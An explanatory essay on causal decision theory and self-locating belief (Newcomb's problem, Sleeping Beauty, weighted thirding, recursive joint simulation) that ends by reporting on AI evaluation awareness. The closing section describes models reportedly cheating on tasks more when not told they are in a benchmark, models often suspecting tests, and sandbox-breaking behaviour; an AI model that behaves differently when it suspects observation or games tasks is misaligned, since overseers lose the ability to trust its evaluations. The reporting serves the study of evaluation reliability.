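Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem fills the opaque box with probability 0.75 if you take one box and 0.25 if you take both. One-boxing is worth $750,000 on average and two-boxing $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a coin. After heads, it decides at random whether to fill the box. After tails, it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds $1 million half the time after heads and every time after tails, which is 75% overall.

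This case has the same structure as Sleeping Beauty. You could be the real participant after heads, the real participant after tails, or the simulation after tails. Halving gives you a credence of 1/4 in being the simulation, and thirding gives you 1/3. CDT recommends taking one box either way, since the expected payoff is higher by $249,250 with halving and by about $332,667 with thirding.

With other payoffs, thirding and halving can lead to different choices. If the transparent box holds $400,000, one-boxing is still worth $750,000, but two-boxing is now worth $650,000. A thirder who follows CDT calculates that one-boxing is worth 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $400,000, or about $66,667, more than two-boxing. For a halver who follows CDT, the difference is 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $400,000 = −$50,000, so the halver takes both boxes and ends up $100,000 poorer on average than by one-boxing.

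Thirding gets this right because the coin-toss model contains 1.5 versions of you on average, and 1.5 × $66,667 is $100,000, the advantage of one-boxing as seen from outside. Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, proves that a thirder who follows CDT always maximises her expected payoff in "additive" games, where each choice adds a fixed amount whatever the other choices are. A halver who follows CDT sometimes fails to maximise her expected payoff in these games.

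When the choices interact, the result is weaker. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that if all the versions of you are exact copies, the ex ante optimal policy is compatible with CDT and thirding. Compatible means that if you expect to follow the policy, no single action looks better to you than following it. Other policies may be compatible too.

### Dependence functions

To go beyond exact copies, you need a way to describe partial dependence. A dependence function is a rule stating how another agent's behaviour varies with your own way of choosing. If you take one box with probability p, the predictor above forecasts one-boxing with probability

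F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

For an exact copy, F(p) = p. For a stranger, F is constant, and for someone who always tries to do the opposite of what you do, F(p) = 1 − p.

In the general theory, you choose a policy p, which assigns a probability to each available action. This determines the policy F(p) of each "dependant", a part of the world whose behaviour varies with yours. Events then unfold one decision at a time, and whichever dependant has to act draws an action at random from its policy. You are normally a dependant yourself, with F(p) = p.

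The function describes what your policy is evidence for, which may differ from what it causes. For example, a predictor might base its prediction on your genes. According to CDT, you should then commit to taking both boxes, however soon after birth you could commit, because the commitment couldn't change your genes. Cooper and colleagues count one-boxing as ex ante optimal even in this case, so they judge policies by an evidential standard. Someone who rejects that standard, as Neal does for predictions from categories, has no reason to want CDT to meet it.

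### Dorothea and Theodora

Dorothea and her identical twin Theodora have robbed a bank, and the police ask each of them to testify against the other. Dorothea can cooperate with her twin by staying silent, or defect by testifying. Theodora takes a sleeping drug that stops her forming memories, and the police wake her twice to ask for her decision. If she defects on either waking, it counts as defecting. Each twin cares only about her own sentence. Dorothea's payoffs are:

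| | Theodora cooperates twice | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Dorothea cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Dorothea defects | 5 | 2 |

So Dorothea always loses 2 by cooperating, and she always gains 3 if Theodora cooperates on both wakings. The twins think alike, so Dorothea treats her own policy as evidence about her sister's.

In the first version of the story, Theodora is the more indecisive twin. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each waking with probability

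F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

F(p) rises from 1/6 when Dorothea always defects to 5/6 when she always cooperates. Dorothea can model this by supposing that, on each waking, Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea, then copies the majority with probability 5/6 and does the opposite with probability 1/6. With q = 1 − p, the chance that at least two of the three simulations cooperate is p³ + 3p²q, and the chance that at most one does is q³ + 3pq². Multiplying these by 5/6 and 1/6 respectively and adding the results gives F(p).

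There are six simulated Dorotheas, three on each waking, and one real one. Thirding therefore gives Dorothea a credence of 6/7 in being simulated.

She can now use CDT. If she is real, cooperating costs her 2. If she is simulated, her vote matters only when the other two simulations disagree, as in Neal's case of three noisy simulations. This has probability 2p(1 − p). Her vote then raises the probability that Theodora cooperates on that waking by 2/3, from 1/6 to 5/6. That helps only if Theodora also cooperates on the other waking, which has probability F(p), and it is then worth 3. So the advantage of cooperating is

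(6/7) × 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) × 2

This is zero when p is about 0.36 or 0.88. At both values, the two actions look equally good to Dorothea, so she has no reason to depart from her policy. It is negative at p = 0, so if she expects to defect, she prefers to defect.

| Probability that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff | Compatible with CDT? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 | Yes |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 | Yes |
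| About 0.88 | 2.19 | Yes |
| 1 | 2.08 | No |

The ex ante optimal policy, 0.88, is compatible, but so are always defecting and 0.36, which is the worst policy available. Always defecting is compatible because if all the other simulations defect, one vote can't change the majority. The policy of 0.36 is compatible because the expected payoff is at a smooth minimum there, where its slope is zero, just as it is at a smooth maximum. If Dorothea expected to cooperate slightly more often than that, cooperating would look better and she would move towards 0.88. If she expected to cooperate slightly less often, she would move towards always defecting.

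### Which dependence functions simulations can reproduce

Only some dependence functions can be modelled by simulations like Theodora's three. If a dependant runs N simulations, the probability of each possible list of results is a product of p's and (1 − p)'s. For each list, the dependant takes a given action with some fixed probability, so the action's total probability is a polynomial in p and 1 − p with no negative coefficients. Cooper and colleagues prove that, conversely, if you can write the probability of every one of the dependant's actions in this way, some number of simulations will reproduce the dependence function.

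The function 4p(1 − p) fails this test, although it is a polynomial. It describes someone who never acts if you always act or never act, but certainly acts if you toss a coin to decide. Suppose she runs N simulations of you. When p = 0, none of them acts, so she must respond to that result by not acting. But when p = 1/2, there is a small chance of the same result, and she then won't act, so she can't be certain to act. When there are just two actions, the polynomials that fail are those that reach 0 or 1 somewhere between p = 0 and p = 1 without being constant.

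In the second version of the story, the function isn't a polynomial at all. While Dorothea is deciding, she takes a drug that has a 20% chance of confusing her so much that she chooses at random. If her policy is to cooperate with probability p, she really cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. She expects Theodora to cooperate on both wakings with this same overall probability, so on each waking Theodora's probability is

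F(p) = √(0.8p + 0.1)

Dorothea's cooperation lowers her payoff by 2, and Theodora's raises it by 3. The two are equally likely to cooperate, so Dorothea's expected payoff is 2 + (0.8p + 0.1). Her best policy is therefore to always cooperate, which gives her an expected payoff of 2.9, compared with 2.1 if she always defects.

No finite number of simulations gives exactly a square root, but Theodora could get close by running N simulations and putting the fraction that cooperate into the function in place of p. If three out of four cooperate, she cooperates with probability √0.7, or about 0.84. Cooper and colleagues prove that this method can approximate any continuous dependence function as closely as you like, and that the best policies for the approximate problems approach the best policies for the real one. In this example, always cooperating is the only policy compatible with CDT once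 N is large enough.

This is an unsatisfying theory of what Dorothea should believe. Her credence in being one of Theodora's simulations is 2N/(2N + 1), which is 99.95% for 1,000 simulations and approaches 1 as the approximation improves. Which policies are compatible can also depend on how you approximate. Adding tiny wiggles to a function barely changes its values but creates level points at the wiggles' peaks and troughs. In one simple problem, Cooper and colleagues use such wiggles to make every policy the limit of compatible ones. The best policies are the only ones that compatible policies are guaranteed to approach whichever approximations you choose.

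A third method avoids the limit. Under CDT, you consider changing one action while otherwise keeping to your policy, so a model has to be accurate only close to the policy you expect to follow. Suppose Dorothea expects always to cooperate. She can imagine that Theodora runs one simulation of her on each waking, then cooperates with probability 0.949 if the simulation cooperates and 0.527 if it defects. This model matches both the value of F at p = 1 and its slope there, which is 0.42. Dorothea could be the simulation on any of Theodora's wakings or the real Dorothea, so her credence in being inside Theodora is 2/3. Cooperating has an advantage of about 0.27, so always cooperating is compatible with CDT. Such a local model exists wherever the dependence function has a well-defined slope. If Dorothea expected to follow a different policy, she would need a different model.

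### Generalised generalised thirding

The last approach drops the simulations. Cooper and colleagues call it "generalised generalised thirding", because "generalised thirding" already names the extension of thirding beyond Sleeping Beauty. It multiplies the expected number of times each dependant acts by a weight ρ, which reflects how strongly that dependant responds to your policy. Your credence in being at a given decision point is that point's share of the weighted total.

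You also need a view about what happens if you choose an action while you are the dependant. With two actions, let t_C be the probability that Theodora cooperates if Dorothea, as Theodora, chooses to cooperate, and let t_D be the probability if she chooses to defect. The theory requires two things:

1. p × t_C + (1 − p) × t_D = F(p)
2. ρ × (t_C − t_D) = F′(p), the slope of F at p

The first condition requires that Theodora act as expected if Dorothea follows her policy. The second requires that the weight and the effect of each choice together account for Theodora's response to a small change in the policy. Since t_C and t_D are probabilities, their difference can't exceed 1, so a dependant that responds strongly to such a change must have a large weight. A dependant that doesn't respond at all can have a weight of zero.

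Cooper and colleagues find a case in which setting t_C to F(1) and t_D to F(0) rules out the ex ante optimal policy. This approach might seem simpler, but it treats choosing an action once as adopting it as your policy.

In the second version of the story, a weight of 2 works for Theodora whatever Dorothea's policy is. Theodora acts twice, so her weighted total is 4. The drug leaves Dorothea in control with probability 0.8. When she is in control, she responds to her policy exactly, with a weight of 1, and when she is confused, she doesn't respond to it, so her total is 0.8. Dorothea's credence that she is Theodora is therefore 4/4.8 = 5/6, and her credence that she is Dorothea is 0.8/4.8 = 1/6.

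Suppose again that she expects always to cooperate. The slope of 0.42 divided by the weight of 2 is 0.21, so choosing to cooperate as Theodora makes Theodora 0.21 more likely to cooperate on that waking. Theodora also cooperates on the other waking with probability 0.95, which makes it 0.2 more likely that she cooperates on both. The advantage of cooperating is

(5/6) × 0.2 × 3 − (1/6) × 2 = 1/6

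and always cooperating is compatible with CDT.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem applies to any number of actions and dependants, as long as the dependence functions are differentiable. A policy is compatible with CDT under these weighted credences if and only if no small shift towards any action would raise your expected payoff to first order. No shift of any size would raise the expected payoff of an ex ante optimal policy, so every such policy is compatible. Where an exact or local simulation model exists, it allows the same policies.

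The proof shows why the weights work. Suppose you change your policy by a tiny amount ε. The chance that this changes what happens at two or more decision points is of order ε², so you can ignore it and consider one changed action at a time. Each decision point then contributes the product of the expected number of times it comes up, the strength of the response there, and the causal effect of acting differently. With the weighted credences, CDT adds up the same terms, each divided by the total weight so that the credences sum to 1. CDT therefore favours an action exactly when shifting towards it would raise the expected payoff. In the example above, the total weight is 4.8, and 4.8 × 1/6 = 0.8, which is the rate at which Dorothea's expected payoff rises with p.

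The theorem implies that CDT permits the best policy, but not that it recommends that policy over the others that pass. The equivalence with small shifts was already known for exact copies, and *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) gives a proof. The weaker test does have a practical advantage. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that finding the best policy in such problems is NP-hard, which makes an efficient general method unlikely, while standard methods can find policies that approximately pass the test. Dorothea could compare the three compatible policies and choose the best, but then she would be relying on the ex ante calculation, which she could have used from the start.

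### Where no beliefs will do

The guarantee holds only if the dependence function is continuous. Cooper and colleagues give an example in which Newcomb's predictor leaves you a bottle of wine, which it has poisoned if it predicted any chance that you would drink it. Good wine is worth 1 to you, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poison is worth −100. The dependence function jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as p, your probability of drinking, rises above zero, so the best policy is never to drink.

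Suppose you expect to follow that policy. If you are the predictor's simulation, your choice makes no difference, because the real you won't drink anyway. If you are the real person, the wine is certainly safe, and drinking it gains you 1. If you give any credence to being real, drinking looks better, so the best policy isn't compatible with CDT.

This argument rests on two assumptions. First, if an exact copy of you may exist, you give some credence to being that copy, and you expect the copy to be more likely to take an action if you choose that action. Second, you give no credence to situations that can't arise, such as facing poisoned wine when you never drink. Both assumptions are hard to give up, and together they imply that no reasonable theory of self-locating belief can make the ex ante optimal policy compatible with CDT in every problem.

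The problem arises because the predictor responds to any probability that you'll drink, however small. A predictor that could only sample your choices wouldn't cause it. If it ran 1,000 simulations of you and poisoned the wine whenever you drank in at least one, the best policy would be to drink with a probability of about 1 in 200,000, and that policy would be compatible.

Allowing stranger beliefs doesn't help much either. A dependant that follows your probability rounded down to a whole percentage is very close to an exact copy, but its dependence function rises in steps. Cooper and colleagues prove that any theory that always permitted the best policy in such cases would have to treat your choice as making no difference whenever you randomise. It would then permit every policy that mixes the two actions, good or bad.

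The theorems also assume that each dependant randomises independently. Suppose you can pay $1 to take one of two boxes. A predictor has simulated you and put $3 in the box that the simulation didn't take, or in a random box if it took neither. If you and the simulation toss separate coins to choose a box, you gain 50 cents on average. If your coins always land the same way, your box is always empty, so the best policy is to take neither. But if you expect to take neither, each box contains $1.50 on average and costs $1, so under CDT you should take one.

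### Beliefs or bookkeeping

Dorothea is supposed to have a credence of 5/6 in being Theodora, but this may not be a belief at all. It could instead be a number that makes CDT's calculations give the right answer.

The weights are not unique, to begin with. Any larger weight will do as well as a given one, because you can reduce the effect of each choice to compensate. These are some of the options in the second version of the story, if Dorothea expects always to cooperate:

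| Total weight on Theodora's wakings | Total weight on Dorothea | Credence in being Theodora | Advantage of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.8 | 53% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 83% | 0.17 |
| 200 | 0.8 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

The advantage multiplied by the total weight is 0.8 in every row, so the same action is best in each. Infinitely many other rows would give the same result. If you increase the weight on Dorothea instead, her credence in being Theodora can be as low as you like without being zero. The simulation models have the same problem. In the first version, Theodora could run a fourth simulation on each waking and ignore it. Her behaviour would be the same, but Dorothea's credence in being simulated would rise from 6/7 to 8/9.

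Someone who thinks these are real beliefs could reply that the facts determine which row is correct. If Theodora runs three simulations, 6/7 is correct, and if she runs four, it's 8/9. This is a good reply when there are simulations to count, but the dependence function doesn't show whether there are any. A participant who faces Neal's category-based predictor, which is right about 77% of the time, could use the coin-toss model and get a credence of about 35% that they are simulated, although that predictor simulates nobody. In some cases the weight can't be a number of simulations. Cooper and colleagues describe a dependence function so steep at p = 1/2 that, with a weight of 2, each choice must completely determine what the dependant does. Two simulations can't both do that, because they might choose differently.

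Cooper and colleagues suggest that you might identify with a prediction even if nobody simulates you, because whether you could be something may depend only on how it behaves or functions. If so, you might treat a prediction that always matches your action as an exact copy. But Dorothea remembers taking one drug and knows that her sister took another. Cooper and colleagues deliberately ignore this sort of evidence, because CDT may fail to permit the best policy if each twin can rule out being the other, as Carlsmith's twins in different hats can. That is a reason to want Dorothea to have some credence in being Theodora, but it isn't evidence that she is.

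Dorothea's motives are odd too. Even when she considers that she might be Theodora, she still wants a short sentence for Dorothea. A selfish woman who thought she was probably Theodora would worry about Theodora's sentence. You can avoid this by supposing that she is a simulated Dorothea in her sister's head who cares about the original, but then the theory needs both the simulation and its concern for the original.

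However, Cooper and colleagues require the credences not to depend on the payoffs. Once Dorothea has chosen her weights, she can use the same ones whether the police offer her a year off her sentence or a holiday. That is some reason to doubt that the credences encode her goals, as Adlam holds purely self-locating credences do, even though this is where you might most expect Adlam to be right. The theory also reduces to ordinary thirding when every dependant is an exact copy with a weight of 1, so anyone who accepts thirding as a theory of belief already accepts part of it. And the credences change smoothly as a copy becomes less exact, which some people will find more natural than a sudden drop to zero.

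Still, good results don't show that a credence is correct. Conitzer makes this point with a game in which Beauty wakes on three days, with no memory of the other days, and presses Left or Right on each. A coin has a 99% chance of landing heads. If it lands heads, she gets $200 for never pressing Right, $300 for pressing it once, nothing for pressing it twice and $100 for pressing it three times. If it lands tails, she gets $100 for each press of Left. She is sure that she makes the same choice on the other two days.

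Beauty wakes three times however the coin lands, so halvers and thirders agree that her credence in heads should be 99%. Under CDT, she should then press Right. If she presses Left on the other days, Right raises her payoff after heads from $200 to $300, and if she presses Right on the other days, it raises it from $0 to $100. So she presses Right every time and gets $99 on average. If she had an absurd credence of 99% in tails, she would press Left every time and get $201 on average, but nobody would conclude from this that she should believe the coin landed tails.

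*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* separates what to believe about your situation from what to maximise given those beliefs. Someone who keeps these questions apart could answer the first with ordinary thirding or halving and the second with the ex ante payoff. She would then choose Dorothea's best policy without any credence in being Theodora. Cooper and colleagues also want beliefs that would justify the policy from Dorothea's own point of view. They seem to have found some for cases where a dependant contains simulations that she can't rule out being. But when it contains none, as with a sister whom she knows she isn't, the weights seem only to express the correlation between the twins as a probability of being somebody else. A defender of CDT who uses them there has accepted that this correlation matters.

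## Artificial agents that are tested and simulated

Dorothea has to suppose that her sister simulates her, but developers do run AI agents in simulated situations, usually to test them. Suppose a company's program pays an invoice on Monday. On Tuesday its developers disconnect it from the bank and run it nine more times with Monday's starting state, inputs and random seed. All ten runs go through the same steps, so nothing in the program's memory or reasoning can show which run is the real one.

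If the program knows that its developers do this, it can know everything about the ten runs and still not know which one it is in. The runs are ten centres in the same world with the same evidence, so the indifference principle gives each a credence of 1/10. Unlike Mara, the program doesn't have to worry that the copies might remember a different school. If the program is a language model, the agent could be either the model or the character the model is producing, but an exact rerun reproduces both.

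The developers can easily make an exact copy of the program, but its circumstances are often hard to copy. Exact reruns only show them what the program has already done. To find out how it would handle an unusual invoice, they have to invent one, and the invented invoice may contain clues that it is fake.

### Whether a program could always tell

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) argues that many programs would be justified in being uncertain whether they are in a test. Developers routinely test simple decision-making programs that can't tell the test from real use. Most of these programs never consider whether they are in a test, but a programmer could easily add a rule that made them do so.

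One objection is that a simulation could never be indistinguishable from reality, even in principle, perhaps because simulated consciousness isn't real consciousness and an agent can tell that its own is real. Kovarik and colleagues leave this open for humans but don't see how it could apply to programs. A program runs on a computer whether its environment is real or simulated, and it learns about that environment only through a stream of bits, which a simulation could in principle reproduce. Even if conscious, human-level AI systems could always tell the difference, simpler programs couldn't.

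They take the practical difficulty more seriously, because a capable agent might find an experiment that exposes the simulation. In one of their examples, Alice and Bob each want to give more to a charity if the other does too. Each gives a trusted third party, Cecile, a program that reads a list of numbers and outputs a donation. If Cecile's computer is secure, neither program can detect whether its output will determine a real donation. But if the programs had to log in to Alice's and Bob's bank accounts and make the payments themselves, Cecile would need convincing replicas of two online banks. It may therefore be useful to ask whether some agent is capable enough to do a given job but simple enough that somebody could build a simulation of the job it couldn't detect.

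A program that already knows about its developers' tests would learn little about the world by finding out that it was in one. If you found out that you were simulated, however, you would have to rethink what the world is like, and you would still not know who was simulating you or why. Much of Birch's objection to the simulation argument doesn't apply to such a program, because the program can have accurate information about the tests in every run.

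### Recursive joint simulation

Kovarik and colleagues use this uncertainty to get programs to cooperate. Suppose two programs act for different owners in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each gets these payoffs for its owner:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 5 | 1 |

Each program's only aim is to increase what its owner receives in the real game, and it keeps this aim when somebody simulates it. The owners can build the programs this way, so this case doesn't require Neal's argument that a simulation would care about its original.

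A single simulation doesn't lead the programs to cooperate. Suppose a device simulates the game once and shows both programs the result before they play. A program that has seen the result knows that it is a real program and that nobody will react to its choice, so it defects. It defects whatever the simulated programs did, so cooperating in the simulation achieves nothing.

The recursive version puts the device inside the simulation too:

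1. With probability 1 − p, the device refuses to run a simulation, and the two programs have to choose immediately.
2. With probability p, it simulates the whole situation, including the device. The simulated device may start a further simulation in the same way, and so on down.
3. Eventually a device refuses. The two programs at that level choose without having seen anything.
4. The pair one level up sees their choices and then chooses. The next pair sees both sets of choices, and this continues up to the real pair.
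5. Only the real pair's choices determine the payoffs.

If each device starts a simulation with probability p = 99% and otherwise refuses, there are 99 levels of simulation on average. A program that has watched seven levels knows how many are below it but not whether there are any above. It is real only if no device above it started a simulation that contains it, so its credence that it is real is 1 − p, or 1%.

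Now suppose both programs follow a rule called grim trigger, under which a program cooperates if every program at the levels below cooperated and defects otherwise. If a program that has seen only cooperation also cooperates, so will every pair above it, and its owner gets 3. If it defects, its owner gets 5 if the program is real, but only 1 if it is simulated, because every pair above it will then defect, including the real pair. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 5(1 − p) + p, or 5 − 4p. Cooperating is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4p, which means p must be at least 1/2.

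| Chance of a further level (p) | Credence in being real | Payoff from defecting | Payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 75% | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 1.4 | 3 |
| 0.99 | 1% | 1.04 | 3 |

CDT is enough for this argument because a simulated program's choice appears on the screen of the pair above and affects what they do. The programs don't need to treat their choices as evidence about each other's, as Carlsmith's twins would have to, and they don't need to be similar.

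### Why this is a repeated game

The same threshold appears in an infinitely repeated game between two players with discount factor p, where each round counts p times as much as the one before. If the weights add up to 1, the round that follows k earlier rounds has weight pᵏ(1 − p).

In the recursive game, pᵏ(1 − p) is the probability that exactly k levels of simulation run. The real pair then chooses after seeing k sets of choices, just as players in the repeated game choose after seeing k rounds. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round because it finishes first, and the real choice to the last. So any pair of strategies has the same expected payoffs in both games, which is what Kovarik and colleagues mean by strategic equivalence. The variance of the payoffs can still differ, because the payoff in the recursive game comes from a single round, while the payoff in the repeated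 game is an average over all rounds.

They also show that the games are equivalent from the point of view of a program inside one of them. A program that has seen seven levels gives probability pⁿ(1 − p) to there being n levels above it, and a player in a repeated game that ends at random would give the same probability to n more rounds. Thirding and halving both lead to this probability, because in any history at most one pair sees exactly seven levels. Lewis's version of halving leads to a different one, because it gives extra probability to histories with fewer levels, just as it gives extra probability to heads once Beauty learns that it is Monday.

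The dispute between thirders and halvers would return if the programs had to consent to each simulation before it ran. Each program would then choose before seeing any levels, and it could face that choice many times without being able to tell the occasions apart.

Because of the equivalence, the less attractive results about repeated games also apply here. Always defecting is still an equilibrium, and if p is high enough, so is almost any arrangement that gives each program more than it could guarantee itself. For example, both programs could cooperate except when the number of levels below is divisible by ten, in which case the first defects while the second cooperates. If the second program deviates, the first defects forever. With p = 0.99, the first program's owner gets about 3.21 on average and the second's gets about 2.69.

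Kovarik and colleagues expect people to use the device only if everyone prefers it to the ordinary game. This condition would probably rule out results worse than mutual defection, but not this one, because 2.69 is much better than 1.

### When a program can tell which level it is on

If the real programs can recognise the real bank, they defect regardless of what they have seen, because nobody is observing them from a higher level. The device is then useless, since no simulated program can influence the real result.

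A fixed limit on the number of levels causes the same problem, even if every simulation is perfect. Suppose the device runs at most three levels, each with probability 0.8 if the one before it ran. A program that has seen three levels must be real, so it defects. A program that has seen two is either real or inside a simulation whose watchers will defect anyway, so it defects too. By the same reasoning, programs that have seen one level or none also defect. An uncertain stopping point prevents this, as long as a further level always remains likely enough.

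Programs may still cooperate if they can only sometimes tell whether they are simulated. Suppose that p is 0.99, that 90% of simulated programs notice a flaw, and that real programs never do. By Bayes' rule, a program that notices no flaw should give odds of 0.99 × 0.1 to 0.01, or 9.9 to 1, that it is simulated. Its credence is about 91%, well above the 50% it needs to cooperate. A program that notices a flaw has even more reason to cooperate, because it knows that a pair above is watching. Cooperation breaks down only if about 99% of simulated programs notice a flaw. With p = 0.6, the threshold is a third, and with p = 0.5, any detectable flaw is enough.

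A high p also makes the scheme more vulnerable to mistaken defections. Suppose the simulated programs are near-copies that can't tell they are simulated, but each defects by mistake 1% of the time. One mistake sets off grim trigger at every level above. With p = 0.99, the real pair sees unbroken cooperation only about 34% of the time, compared with about 97% for p = 0.6. A more forgiving rule would help, as it does in ordinary repeated games where players make mistakes. But the owners would still face a tradeoff, because adding levels helps to hide flaws but creates more chances for a mistake.

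### How often current systems suspect a test

Current AI systems often consider that they may be in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of runs of one such test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. That figure alone doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real use. If it considered this just as often during real work, its doing so would be no evidence that it was in a test.

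Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in the system card published with Claude Sonnet 5 that the model voiced awareness of being tested significantly more than earlier models did. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic also looked for signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a choice. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), Anthropic found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. The post criticises the Mythos 5.2 card for giving little idea of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

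Developers accept that this makes test results harder to interpret. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the model's suspicion makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes a stronger example from the card for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. The evaluation group Apollo Research saw the model voice so much awareness of being tested that the group didn't expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments.

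In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by stating that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same statement lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The post calls its results tentative, but if they hold up, a developer who measured cheating only in obvious tests could underestimate it about fivefold.

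One remedy is to make tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes a test setting that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real deployment data. Another is to train models to behave the same way whatever they suspect. In its published principles for Claude, Anthropic allows the model to say that it thinks it is in a test, but advises it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Claude is supposed to behave well in a test because the situation might be real, unlike Kovarik and colleagues' programs, which cooperate because they might be simulated.
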